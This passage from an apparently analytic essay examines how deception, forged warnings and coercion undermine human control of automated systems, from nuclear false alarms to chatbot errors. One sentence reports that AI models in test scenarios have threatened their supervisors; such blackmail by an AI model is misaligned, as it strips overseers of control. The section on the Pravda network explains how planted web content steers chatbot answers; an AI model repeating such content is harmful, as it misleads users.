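When half of the drivers believed the reports, 9.28% of journeys became slower and 7.33% became faster. Some streets had less traffic, and closing a road can occasionally improve the flow of traffic elsewhere, an effect called Braess's paradox. When the attacker chose the ten stretches at random, 5.49% of journeys became slower and 5.57% became faster, so an attacker who wants to do harm has to choose well. Waniek and colleagues prove that finding the most disruptive choice is NP-complete, which means that no known method can do it quickly for every large road network.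 The attacker in their simulation used a rough approximation.

In the model, drivers take the shortest route by distance, ignoring live traffic, and nobody corrects the false reports for 24 hours. Both assumptions probably make the disruption worse than it would be in a city where many drivers use navigation apps. An app that measures the speed of cars would detect that the supposedly blocked road was clear and could send drivers back to it. But if the app accepted the false report, it would also divert drivers who had never received a message.

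### Planted stories in AI assistants' answers

People can often tell that a website is dubious from its name, its style or its other stories. An AI assistant that uses the site may repeat its claims in clear, neutral prose, without most of those warning signs.

At least one propaganda operation seems to rely on automated systems passing on false information. Pravda (Russian for "truth"), a Moscow-based network of websites, aims to influence chatbots' answers rather than persuade readers directly, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* counts 150 web domains and about 3.6 million articles. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested leading chatbots on false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims 33.5% of the time, identified them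 as disinformation 48.2% of the time, and gave an inconclusive answer the rest of the time.

NewsGuard also audits chatbots on false claims in the news. Euronews (2025) reported in September that about one in three answers in NewsGuard's audit contained a falsehood. Over the previous year, companies had given their chatbots access to the web and made them refuse fewer questions, which gave the chatbots more chances to repeat false claims. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that these changes made the chatbots more useful and, for some questions, more accurate, but also led them to spread more misinformation.

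In January 2026, 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). This may be a slight improvement on earlier audits, but a difference of a few percentage points is weak evidence, because each audit uses whichever false stories are circulating at the time and this one used only ten.

NewsGuard asks about claims it knows to be false and that somebody is trying to spread, so the figures don't mean that more than a quarter of everything chatbots say about the news is wrong. A chatbot that repeats a claim from the Pravda network may also have found it elsewhere. Citations are better evidence of where an answer came from. Blocking a list of known websites was evidently not enough to stop Microsoft's Copilot from citing the network. The Decoder reported that Copilot stopped quoting the network's websites in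 March 2025 and then began to cite the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform.

An assistant is most likely to repeat a planted story when little else has been written about the subject. Lawfare calls such gaps "data voids". Once a false story has spread across enough obscure sites, an assistant that searches for the subject may find hardly anything else. One of NewsGuard's questions was about Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament. Reliable reporting in English is presumably much scarcer on him than on an American president.

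Even less has been published about a small supplier that a finance clerk has never heard of. NewsGuard tested assistants on questions about the news, so its percentages do not show how often an assistant would say a fraudulent company was legitimate. But a criminal would need far fewer than 3.6 million articles to dominate the search results for such a company, and a clerk who checked the answer with a second assistant might only get another summary of the same pages.

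## False warnings and forged orders when there is little time to check

A finance clerk who doubts an AI assistant's answer about a supplier can leave the invoice until the next day. Other people in control of automated systems have to decide within minutes and trust most of the information the system gives them. The extreme case is a warning of nuclear attack, because responding to a false one could kill millions of people and could not be undone.

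### Deciding in minutes

A nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. Detecting it, confirming the attack and briefing the president take up most of that time, which might leave the president only two or three minutes to decide whether to fire back, according to *When it comes to nukes and AI, people are worried about the wrong thing* (2025). A missile from a submarine could arrive sooner. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon rang Colonel William Odom, an assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, because a warning system had falsely indicated a missile launch off the coast of Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes Odom saying it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

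Leaders have little time to check a warning partly because of policy. Dumbacher (2025), in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, explains that the United States and Russia both keep their forces ready to "launch on warning", which means firing as soon as they detect incoming missiles. An American president may choose to wait, since the country could still retaliate after being hit. But a president who believes the warning will be under great pressure to act before the missiles land.

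This pressure weakens the president's control, even though the president formally makes the decision and by law need not consult anyone. The president has no time to question the people who read the radar, and so relies on a summary whose contents officials have chosen. Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that automation bias also gets worse under time pressure and stress. Leaders in a hurry tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) gives the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which advisers proposed many of the most dangerous options in the first days but had time to drop them.

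The decision to launch a nuclear missile is also final, because nobody can recall the missile. Share prices, by contrast, recovered within minutes of the false report from the Associated Press's account.

### The training data at NORAD

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, showed what looked like a huge Soviet missile strike but was a training simulation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes the error to a technician who mistakenly loaded a training tape into a live computer. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) describes the transfer of the simulation as inexplicable.

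Alarms went off at several command centres. UPI (2019) reported that the military's computer network could order preparations for war, including sending bombers into the air, without human approval. Bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war took off without the president on board.

In the usual account, Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning. Unredacted (2012) quotes the former CIA director Robert Gates, who heard from Brzezinski that Odom reported about 250 missiles. Global Issues puts the number at 2,200 and adds that Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter to recommend retaliation when he learned the alarm was false. The story of the call seems to depend on Brzezinski's memory, but declassified documents confirm that the alarm happened.

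Satellite data, which did not come from the faulty computer, ended the false alarm. After six minutes, satellites had still not confirmed any missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Another screen connected to the same computer would have shown the same false attack.

Some invented numbers illustrate why this independence matters. Suppose there is a real attack on one night in 100,000, and that a warning computer always detects it but also gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. By Bayes' rule, an alarm then means that the probability of an attack is only about 1%:

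P(attack | alarm) ≈ 0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 1%

If a second, independent sensor with the same error rates also gives an alarm, the probability rises to about 91%. If the second sensor only repeats the first one's data, the probability stays at 1%, but the person in control still sees two alarms and may feel as certain as if the sensors were independent.

Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, argues in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025) that AI cannot solve what he calls the "test tape" problem. He reasons that recognising the tape would take knowledge from outside the command system. That is right if the AI sees only the data on the training tape, which people designed to look like an attack. An AI that also received the satellite signals might have noticed, as the staff did, that they did not match the tape.

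### The Soviet satellite warning

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. The supervisor on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm was false. Dumbacher writes that Soviet leaders would otherwise have had reason to fire their own missiles.

Petrov explained in later interviews that the system had shown only five missiles, and that nobody would start a nuclear war with so few. He also distrusted the system, which was new, and radar on the ground had not detected anything. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as the flames of missile engines.

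The silent radar in 1983 was weaker evidence of a false alarm than the satellite data had been in 1979, because missiles that far away might not yet have come over the horizon. Petrov therefore relied largely on his judgement of how an enemy would behave, and a forger could anticipate that judgement. The NORAD tape simulated the kind of massive attack he would have expected, so if he had seen 2,200 missiles on his screen, he would have lost his best reason to doubt the warning.

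Petrov had no authority to launch anything. He controlled what his superiors heard, and in a crisis that may matter nearly as much.

### Deepfakes combined with automated warning

There is no public record of a deepfake setting off a nuclear alert. Such scenarios are hypothetical, although people already use some of the methods they involve.

Lin describes three scenarios in *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* (2026). They concern Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that leads to a crisis in Europe, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), which published the essay. In these scenarios, AI shapes how governments see each other, contaminates intelligence, and disrupts the signals that nuclear-armed states use to show their intentions, according to Drollette's *Disinformation as a multiplier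 of existential threat* (2026).

In an extract republished by the Genetic Literacy Project (2026), Lin argues that deepfakes, invented eyewitness accounts and manipulated satellite data overload analysts, who have to treat every plausible lead as potentially meaningful. This can happen even if no one fully believes a particular fake. During a crisis over Taiwan, for instance, analysts might spend hours checking fake videos of troops boarding ships and have little time left for the genuine ones. Slovic and Lin (2026) similarly argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm leaders with information.

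Disinformation could also make a false alarm more believable. In the invented example above, suppose a week of forged reports convinces a president that the chance of an attack tonight is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. A single alarm would then raise the president's estimate to 50% instead of 1%, and the forger would not need access to the warning system.

These scenarios show how a crisis could develop, but not how likely one is. Drollette cites a real episode as a reason to take them seriously. In October 2022, Russia spread false claims that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Polina Sinovets, whose article Drollette introduces, argues that President Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to justify in advance a possible Russian nuclear strike. If Sinovets is right, a government has already used disinformation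 in a nuclear crisis, though it did not trick anyone into a launch.

Dumbacher writes that AI systems interpreting warning data might report an attack that wasn't happening. They would have few good examples to learn from, since nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and engineers would have to train them on missile tests, space tracking and synthetic data. Officials checking the warning would look partly at foreign news and social media, where they might find a deepfake like the one in 2023 that made people believe Putin had announced a full mobilisation. The false warning and the fake video would seem to confirm each other, even if they were unrelated.

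Both errors would have to reach officials within the same few minutes, which is unlikely in peacetime but less so in a crisis, when fakes might circulate for weeks. The first error also depends on a use of AI that may not exist yet. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that American warning systems are semi-automated and that human operators still interpret what they detect. But the Pentagon has announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify threats.

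AI could also prevent false alarms. Agahi describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to determine whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could recognise a faulty sensor. Dumbacher would still keep AI out of nuclear warning entirely, while Agahi thinks the result depends on the AI's reliability and the safeguards around it. Reliability is hard to establish because engineers can test whether a program ignores sunlight on clouds, but have no real nuclear attack to test it on.

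### The forged surrender

In March 2022, about three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a deepfake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. Hackers placed the message on a Ukrainian television channel's website, and the video spread widely on social media. No Ukrainian unit is known to have surrendered because of it.

The fake video of Zelensky was crude. The head did not fit the stiff body, and the voice was too deep. Ukraine's government had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might appear, and Zelensky quickly released a real one denying it. Today's software would produce a better fake, but a president could still reply.

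The video also bypassed the chain of command. Soldiers had time to ask the commanders they take orders from, who would have known nothing about a surrender. In *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, a report for the American think tank Brookings, Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023) list forged military orders among the uses of deepfakes but expect that such tactics "can and often will fail".

A forged order to launch nuclear missiles would face stricter checks. Coda Story describes an American launch crew who need the correct codes and must act together, so imitating the president's voice would not be enough. It would probably be easier to deceive the president, whose order would then be genuine and pass every check.

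### Redundancy, promises and human judgement

After the 1979 alarm, NORAD made sure training tapes could no longer run on its main system. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that the defence secretary told Carter to expect another false alert but said "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis. More false warnings soon followed, some caused by worn-out computer chips. After one on 3 June 1980, officers held an emergency conference to assess the threat. A White House memo, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that when almost identical data appeared three days later, officers dealt with the warning without such a conference, though some bomber crews still started their engines.

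People stopped all six of these false alarms: Odom's, the NORAD tape, three more American malfunctions that Global Issues counts in the following months, and Petrov's. Taken alone, six false alarms without a launch are statistically compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a launch probability as high as 39% per alarm. The true figure is probably far lower, since staff have dismissed many lesser alarms and none of the six seems to have reached a head of state for a decision. But the record provides no evidence of how a leader would respond if one did.

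Just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly said that they intend to keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025). President Biden and China's President Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control these decisions, and an American defence law for 2025 calls for a human in the loop.

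Shanahan notes that the agreement with China is not binding. It also covers only the decision to launch, not the information behind it, so the computer network that could order bombers into the air in 1979 would not have violated it. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States made a broader promise to keep humans involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions. How they apply this in practice is unclear. Hirsh (2025) reported in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* that Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists could find no standing Pentagon guidance on AI in nuclear command.

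*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the greater danger is AI leading people to make bad choices, and treats AI launching missiles by itself as a distraction. Political leaders are too sure of their own judgement to hand their most important decision to AI, and armed forces gain little from using AI to launch missiles because they mostly choose nuclear targets in advance. However, an AI arms race can make governments feel less secure, and disinformation can mislead them. New weapons that use AI to manoeuvre around sensors could also cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than 10.

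This is a good argument against worrying only about machines that launch missiles, but it is no reason to worry less about deceived leaders. According to the same article, American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images online.

### Is it enough that a human decides?

Lin asks what "in the loop" would mean if an AI model produced everything on the president's screens. An incident in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, suggests an answer. An American military analyst asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

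Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship* that aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials checked the underlying intelligence and found the mistake. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed sources, one of whom said that the intelligence report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026) suggests in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required China to respond with force and both sides to keep escalating.

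Humans made every decision in this case. The familiar format probably made the chatbot's guess look as if other people had already checked it. Officials caught the error because they had access to the original intelligence and enough time to read it. They could have waited another day and still boarded the ship, but a president facing a missile warning may have only three minutes.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition explains why a human decision is not enough for human control. A president whose only information is a false warning would give the same order whether or not there were any missiles, so the order does not track the facts. The president's control is diminished if a malfunction caused the warning, and involuntary if someone forged it to provoke a launch, however freely the president seems to choose.

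Keeping a human in charge still prevents a faulty program from launching missiles by itself. To stop a false warning as well, that person needs evidence or knowledge from outside the system that produced the warning, and time to use it. In a rough assessment of AI in nuclear command, Lin judges that the people monitoring the situation have enough time to review an AI system's output, but that the decision-makers do not. Someone in a monitoring role, like Petrov, therefore has to catch a false warning before it reaches the president.

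## Threats and pressure on the person in control

A threat changes what a person stands to lose without changing what they know. A finance clerk may approve a payment they know is fraudulent because someone is holding their child. Evidence from outside the system can help a president recognize a false warning, but it can't help this clerk, who already knows about the fraud. Pressure of this kind ranges from kidnapping to the fear of losing a job, and philosophers disagree about how much of it is coercion.

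### When a threat coerces

Most modern work on coercion starts from an article that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his conditions, all of which must hold. For a criminal who wants a clerk to approve a payment, they are:

1. The criminal aims to stop the clerk from refusing.
2. The criminal communicates a claim to the clerk.
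3. According to the claim, the criminal will respond to a refusal with something that makes refusing less attractive to the clerk than paying.
4. The clerk finds the claim credible.
5. The clerk does not refuse.
6. Part of the clerk's reason is to make the threatened response less likely.

Under the fifth condition, a threat that fails is only attempted coercion. Some philosophers object that the criminal has done the same thing whether or not the clerk gives in. But Nozick's version seems right for questions of control, because a clerk who refuses has kept control of the payment, though perhaps with terrible consequences. The sixth condition excludes people who comply for some other reason. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in another encyclopedia, gives the example of someone who thinks a robber's gun is fake but hands over the money out of pity.

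The fourth condition depends on what the clerk believes, so a bluff can be coercive. Nozick's account therefore supports treating a faked kidnapping as coercion as well as deception, though Susser and colleagues' view suggested otherwise.

Nozick's six conditions for coercion leave out direct force, such as pushing a clerk's finger onto a fingerprint reader. Kiener calls this physical coercion, and calls coercion by threats volitional because the victim still has to act. Nozick's conditions also set no minimum for how bad the threat must be. A clerk who approved a fraudulent payment to avoid a rude email would meet all six, so a definition of coercion must also require that the threat left no acceptable alternative.

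### Worse off than what?

Threats and offers have the same logical form. "Approve this and I'll leave your family alone" and "approve this and I'll give you £10,000" both attach a consequence to a clerk's choice. The usual distinction is that a threat would make the clerk worse off than some baseline, and an offer would not. The first proposal is a threat because the clerk's family would normally be safe, and the second is an offer, though a corrupt one, because clerks do not normally receive £10,000 from strangers.

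The baseline is harder to identify when what normally happens is wrong. In Nozick's example, a slave owner beats a slave every day, and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating the slave. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal counts as a threat.

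The philosopher Alan Wertheimer defined coercion by morality rather than by what people prefer. If preferences decided every case, an electricity company that cuts off customers for not paying would be coercing them, because most people would like free electricity. Wertheimer considered a proposal a coercive threat if it would leave people worse off than they ought to be, usually by violating their rights, and if they have no reasonable choice but to give in. What counts as reasonable depends on the demand. Someone threatened with a beating may have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but they could still reasonably refuse to commit murder.

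Kiener describes an objection to such moral definitions. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" may be acting rightly, yet most people would say that the officer is coercing the gunman. If they are right, coercion is not always wrong. The choice of definition matters a good deal when an employer makes the threat, but not much when a kidnapper does, because a kidnapping is a threat by any baseline.

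### A coerced expert is still coerced

A supervisor held at gunpoint may still be able to understand, override and stop a system, as the EU's AI Act requires, but the person with the gun controls what the supervisor does. Training would not change this, and expertise can make someone a better target, since a criminal who wants a payment released gains nothing by threatening a person who doesn't know how to release it.

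Joel Feinberg's account of coercion, also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is more useful for thinking about protection. He argues that a coercer takes control of the victim's options so that the victim cannot both refuse the demand and escape the harm. Better information doesn't change those options, but requiring a second person in another building to approve payments does, because the clerk can no longer give the criminal what they want. A compulsory delay also changes them by giving the police time to act, as does a duress signal that secretly calls for help.

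These measures protect the clerk only if criminals know about them beforehand. A kidnapper who learns after taking a hostage that a second person must approve the payment may threaten that person too, or hurt the clerk for failing to pay.

### Attacks on cryptocurrency holders

Cryptocurrency holders can often transfer their money without a second person's approval. Moyo (2026), in *Crypto holders becoming targets for kidnappers*, explains that they can hold millions of dollars that a smartphone or small hardware device can unlock, and that transfers are almost instant and irreversible. A bank might question a customer who suddenly sent everything to a stranger, but cryptocurrency software usually checks only for the right key. Like the user of an AI assistant, the holder has every kind of control, so a criminal needs to coerce only one person.

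In January 2025, kidnappers in France took David Balland, a co-founder of the hardware wallet company Ledger, and his partner from their home. They cut off one of Balland's fingers and demanded a cryptocurrency ransom from another Ledger founder before police freed him. Four months later, prosecutors in New York charged two men with holding and torturing an Italian man for more than two weeks to get the password to his bitcoin. He escaped. Because the kidnappers in France put pressure on one founder by seizing another, protecting only the people who can authorise transfers is not enough.

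Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency transactions, estimates that violent attackers took $58 million from holders in 2025 and more than $30 million in the first part of 2026. Moyo reports the company's warning that 2026 could become the worst year on record if the trend continues. Whether the trend points to a record depends on which months the 2026 estimate covers. If it stops at the end of June, the same pace would produce about $60 million for the year, slightly more than in 2025. If it runs to early August, when Muncaster (2026) reported it in *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses*, the same pace would produce only about $50 million.

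Chainalysis's worldwide estimate for violent thefts of cryptocurrency leaves out failed attacks, and some victims presumably never tell anyone. Even so, violence appears to bring in far less than deception. The FBI's total for business email compromise in 2025 was more than 50 times that estimate. An impostor can approach thousands of companies from another country, while a kidnapper has to find and hold a victim and risk a long prison sentence.

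### Fake kidnappings

Criminals can avoid most of the risks of kidnapping by pretending to have a hostage. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025) warns that criminals alter photographs from social media and send them to relatives as proof that a kidnapped person is alive. They usually make first contact by text message and often threaten extreme violence unless the family pays at once. Some set the pictures to disappear before anyone can notice a missing scar or tattoo.

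A voice can also be used to pressure someone. Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, told a US Senate subcommittee in June 2023 about a call in which she heard what sounded like her 15-year-old daughter sobbing. A man demanded $1 million, then reduced this to $50,000. While DeStefano kept him talking, other people reached her daughter, who was safe. DeStefano had been certain that the voice was her daughter's. There is no public proof that AI produced it.

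A fake kidnapper does not hold the hostage, so the person being threatened can end the threat by confirming that the relative is safe. That was not possible in Balland's case, because the kidnapping was real. According to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *FBI Alert*, the FBI advises people always to try to contact the relative before considering a payment, and to take a screenshot of any proof-of-life picture.

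People may reasonably give in to a threat even when they think it is probably fake. If a parent would give $1 million to save their child, and paying a caller $5,000 would secure the child's release, then even a 1% chance that the kidnapping is real makes paying worthwhile, because 1% of $1 million is $10,000. A parent who is 99% sure that a kidnapping is fake may therefore reasonably pay, whereas a clerk who is just as sure that the chief executive's voice is fake will refuse. Software that detects cloned voices would have to be almost perfect to change the parent's decision, but hearing from the child would change it immediately.

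The FBI's warning is about families who pay with their own money. A criminal could make the same call to a finance clerk and ask for the company's money, which the clerk would probably find easier to give than their own.

### Blackmail with sexual deepfakes

In June 2023 the FBI warned that criminals were turning ordinary photographs of people, including children, into sexual images and threatening to publish them. The victim already knows the image is fake, so contacting a relative or examining the image would not help. The threat to publish it is still real, and the harm comes from other people believing the image is genuine, or from the humiliation of having them see it at all.

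Official figures do not show how common blackmail with fabricated images is. The FBI received more than 54,000 reports of sexual blackmail in 2024, up from about 34,000 in 2023, but these totals combine genuine and fabricated images.

A blackmailer could demand a password or an approval instead of money. Whether the victim would then be exercising control involuntarily depends on how bad publication would be for them. An employee who trusted their managers' promise to support blackmail victims might find reporting the threat an acceptable alternative, but a teacher who expected to lose their job and friends might not. The blackmailer's power therefore depends partly on how the victim's employer and colleagues would react, which an organisation can influence before any threat arrives. The blackmailer could also be an AI model, since models in test scenarios have threatened the people supervising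 them.

### Pressure to follow an algorithm at UnitedHealth

Employers can usually put pressure on the person in control without threatening violence. UnitedHealth Group, a large American health company, owns a subsidiary, naviHealth, that reviews how long older patients may stay in nursing facilities after leaving hospital. Its software, nH Predict, estimates the length of a stay from data on similar patients. The company renamed the subsidiary Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

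In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealthcare, accusing it of using the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors to refuse care. Payerchin reported that month in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* that the case could involve thousands of people in 21 states. The complaint also alleges that staff had to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted, and that the company disciplined or dismissed those who did not.

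If the target applied to each patient, it left almost no room for judgement, because 1% of a predicted 20-day stay is about five hours. If it applied to the average across an employee's patients, the employee could allow one patient a longer stay only by shortening another's.

UnitedHealth Group denies that it uses nH Predict to refuse care. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a division of work between about 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals) and about 122 doctors. Coordinators can approve a longer stay but cannot refuse one. If they are unsure whether a patient still qualifies, they refer the case to a doctor, who decides by Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the software to help plan a patient's return home and schedule case reviews,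 but they make the final decision on the schedule.

Even if this reply is true, it does not answer the allegation about pressure. A coordinator who feared missing a target could schedule reviews earlier and refer more patients to the doctors without refusing care. The doctors' decisions would then determine whether patients lost care they needed. If the doctors judged each case afresh, they could correct the effect of the pressure, but every extra referral would give them another chance to make a mistake.

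Other evidence is suggestive at best. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites a Senate investigation that found that the insurer's rate of refusing care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The new reviewers and software arrived together, so it is unclear which was responsible for the increase. The rate may also include rehabilitation hospitals, where the company says it does not use the software.

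The claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate is even weaker. It circulated on social media again in September 2026, as Potter (2026) describes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. The complaint bases the figure on the share of appealed refusals that were overturned. Very few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than the rest.

By late September 2026, no court had decided whether the allegations were true. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two remaining contract claims depend on whether the company kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over records of how it had evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators since November 2017. The company had argued that such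 records were irrelevant and too sensitive to disclose. They should be the best available evidence of how much pressure the coordinators were under.

The court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed on behalf of all the affected patients. On 1 September it let the company add a new defence and gave the patients' side until 14 October to name its experts, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026). UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026) identifies the defence as the filed rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would in effect change prices a regulator has approved.

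### Is the fear of dismissal coercion?

Suppose the allegations are true, and a nurse ends a patient's stay on the predicted day because she fears losing her job. Wertheimer's approach suggests that an employer who tells employees "do your job or I will fire you" is not coercing them, because they have no right to be paid for work they refuse to do, and dismissal would leave them no worse off than they ought to be. In Loi and Spielkamp's terms, the nurse's use of the software would then be induced acceptance, and her control would be diminished rather than involuntary.

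In his 2012 essay *Coercion in Employment*, the philosopher Scott Anderson looks at how much power an employer has. Employers can coerce staff who might be unable to pay for necessities such as food, housing and health care if they lost their jobs. They need not state a threat, because people who have seen colleagues dismissed for displeasing the boss can infer it. A programmer with several good offers from other companies can ignore a threat that would terrify someone with no savings in a town with few jobs.

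Anderson counts a powerful employer's demands as coercive when the employer uses its power for purposes of its own choosing, as in demanding sex from an employee. Some demands are not coercive because the market forces the employer to make them, since a business that cannot get its staff to do productive work will fail. Anderson concedes that many cases are hard to classify. A company might ban unscheduled toilet breaks because it has to in order to survive in a fiercely competitive industry, or only to make a little more profit, and comparing similar companies will not always show which.

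Both approaches depend on whether following the prediction was a legitimate part of the nurse's job, which limits their disagreement about her case. An employer may tell staff to use certain software and to explain why they depart from its estimates. But this company had promised its customers that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. If it punished the nurse for using her clinical judgement, it was punishing her for doing what it had said she would do. Wertheimer could call that a wrongful threat, and Anderson could call it a use of power that the work did not require. It would still be coercion only if she had no acceptable alternative, and a licensed nurse can often find another job. An older colleague supporting a family on one income might not be able to, so the same target could be coercive for one coordinator but only a source of pressure for another.

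Pressure may be bad for the nurse even if the employer has every right to apply it. In *Coercion*, Garnett distinguishes coercion as a wrong that somebody commits from coercion as something bad for the person who undergoes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks it is bad for that person because their will is subjected to someone else's. This second idea is more relevant to control. A nurse who believes a patient needs another week, but sends him home because of a target, is carrying out her manager's judgement whether or not the target was fair.

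The company still has control in that case, since its managers are getting what they asked for, but it has lost the independent judgement that the nurse was supposed to add. Automation bias has a similar effect. An auditor could not distinguish it from pressure on the nurses by planting errors and counting the corrections, because the nurses could notice every error and be afraid to say so. The auditor would have to ask them in confidence what they would have decided if nobody were measuring them against the prediction.

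## When true warnings and genuine orders are rejected

Someone who has heard many warnings about fakes may refuse an instruction that is right, whereas a nurse who fears dismissal may follow one she believes is wrong. For example, a chief executive might learn that a finance clerk is about to pay a fraudster, and phone to stop the payment. The clerk, having just taken a course on cloned voices, might think the call is fake, hang up and make the payment.

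If the clerk in a payment system ignores the real chief executive, the chief executive can no longer stop the system and so has less control over it. The system then fails Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, just as it would if the clerk obeyed an impostor. Stanislav Petrov was right to doubt the Soviet satellite warning in 1983, but a supervisor with the same doubts about a true warning would have kept it from the people who needed it.

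### The liar's dividend

In *Deep Fakes*, the legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage liars gain once people know how convincing fakes can be. A politician who appears in a damaging but genuine video can call it a deepfake, and the public has some reason to believe the claim. Chesney and Citron argue that the dividend grows as people learn more about deepfakes, so teaching the public about them also helps liars.

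*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expresses the idea as a probability. Someone sees a genuine recording that a detector has accepted, and the liar's dividend is the chance, as far as the viewer can tell, that it is fake anyway. Suppose the detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. If the viewer thinks that 1% of all recordings are fake, the dividend is tiny:

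P(fake | accepted) = (0.01 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.2%

If the viewer thinks half of them are fake, it rises to about 17%, though neither the recording nor the detector has changed. A liar can therefore benefit from exaggerating how many fakes there are, without making any.

Doubt about a video can threaten a government. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) mentions a video that showed Gabon's president in good health. An allegation that the video was a deepfake helped provoke a failed coup attempt.

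Schiff and colleagues also ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Most read about it, but in two of the experiments some watched a video instead. In four experiments, the researchers then gave participants either no response from the politician or an invented one that falsely dismissed the story as fake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents. The researchers told participants afterwards that these responses were made up.

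When people had read about the scandal, the first version raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations on average and the second by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. When people had watched video of the scandal instead, only one of four tests found that the claims had an effect, which was 0.14 standard deviations when politicians blamed their opponents just after the 2022 elections.

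It is less clear that people believed the claims. In the last experiment, 44% of participants who saw no response thought the politician had made the remark, compared with 36% and 35% of those who saw the two versions of the claim. Earlier experiments, which asked about belief less precisely, found no such drop. Calling the story fake earned more support than apologising, but not significantly more than a plain denial. Some of the dividend may therefore be the benefit liars have always gained from denial.

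### From voters to operators

Operators would probably be harder than voters to fool into rejecting the truth. A voter may want an excuse to keep supporting a politician and loses nothing by accepting a bad one. An operator usually has no such loyalty, has to answer for the result, and can often call someone to check.

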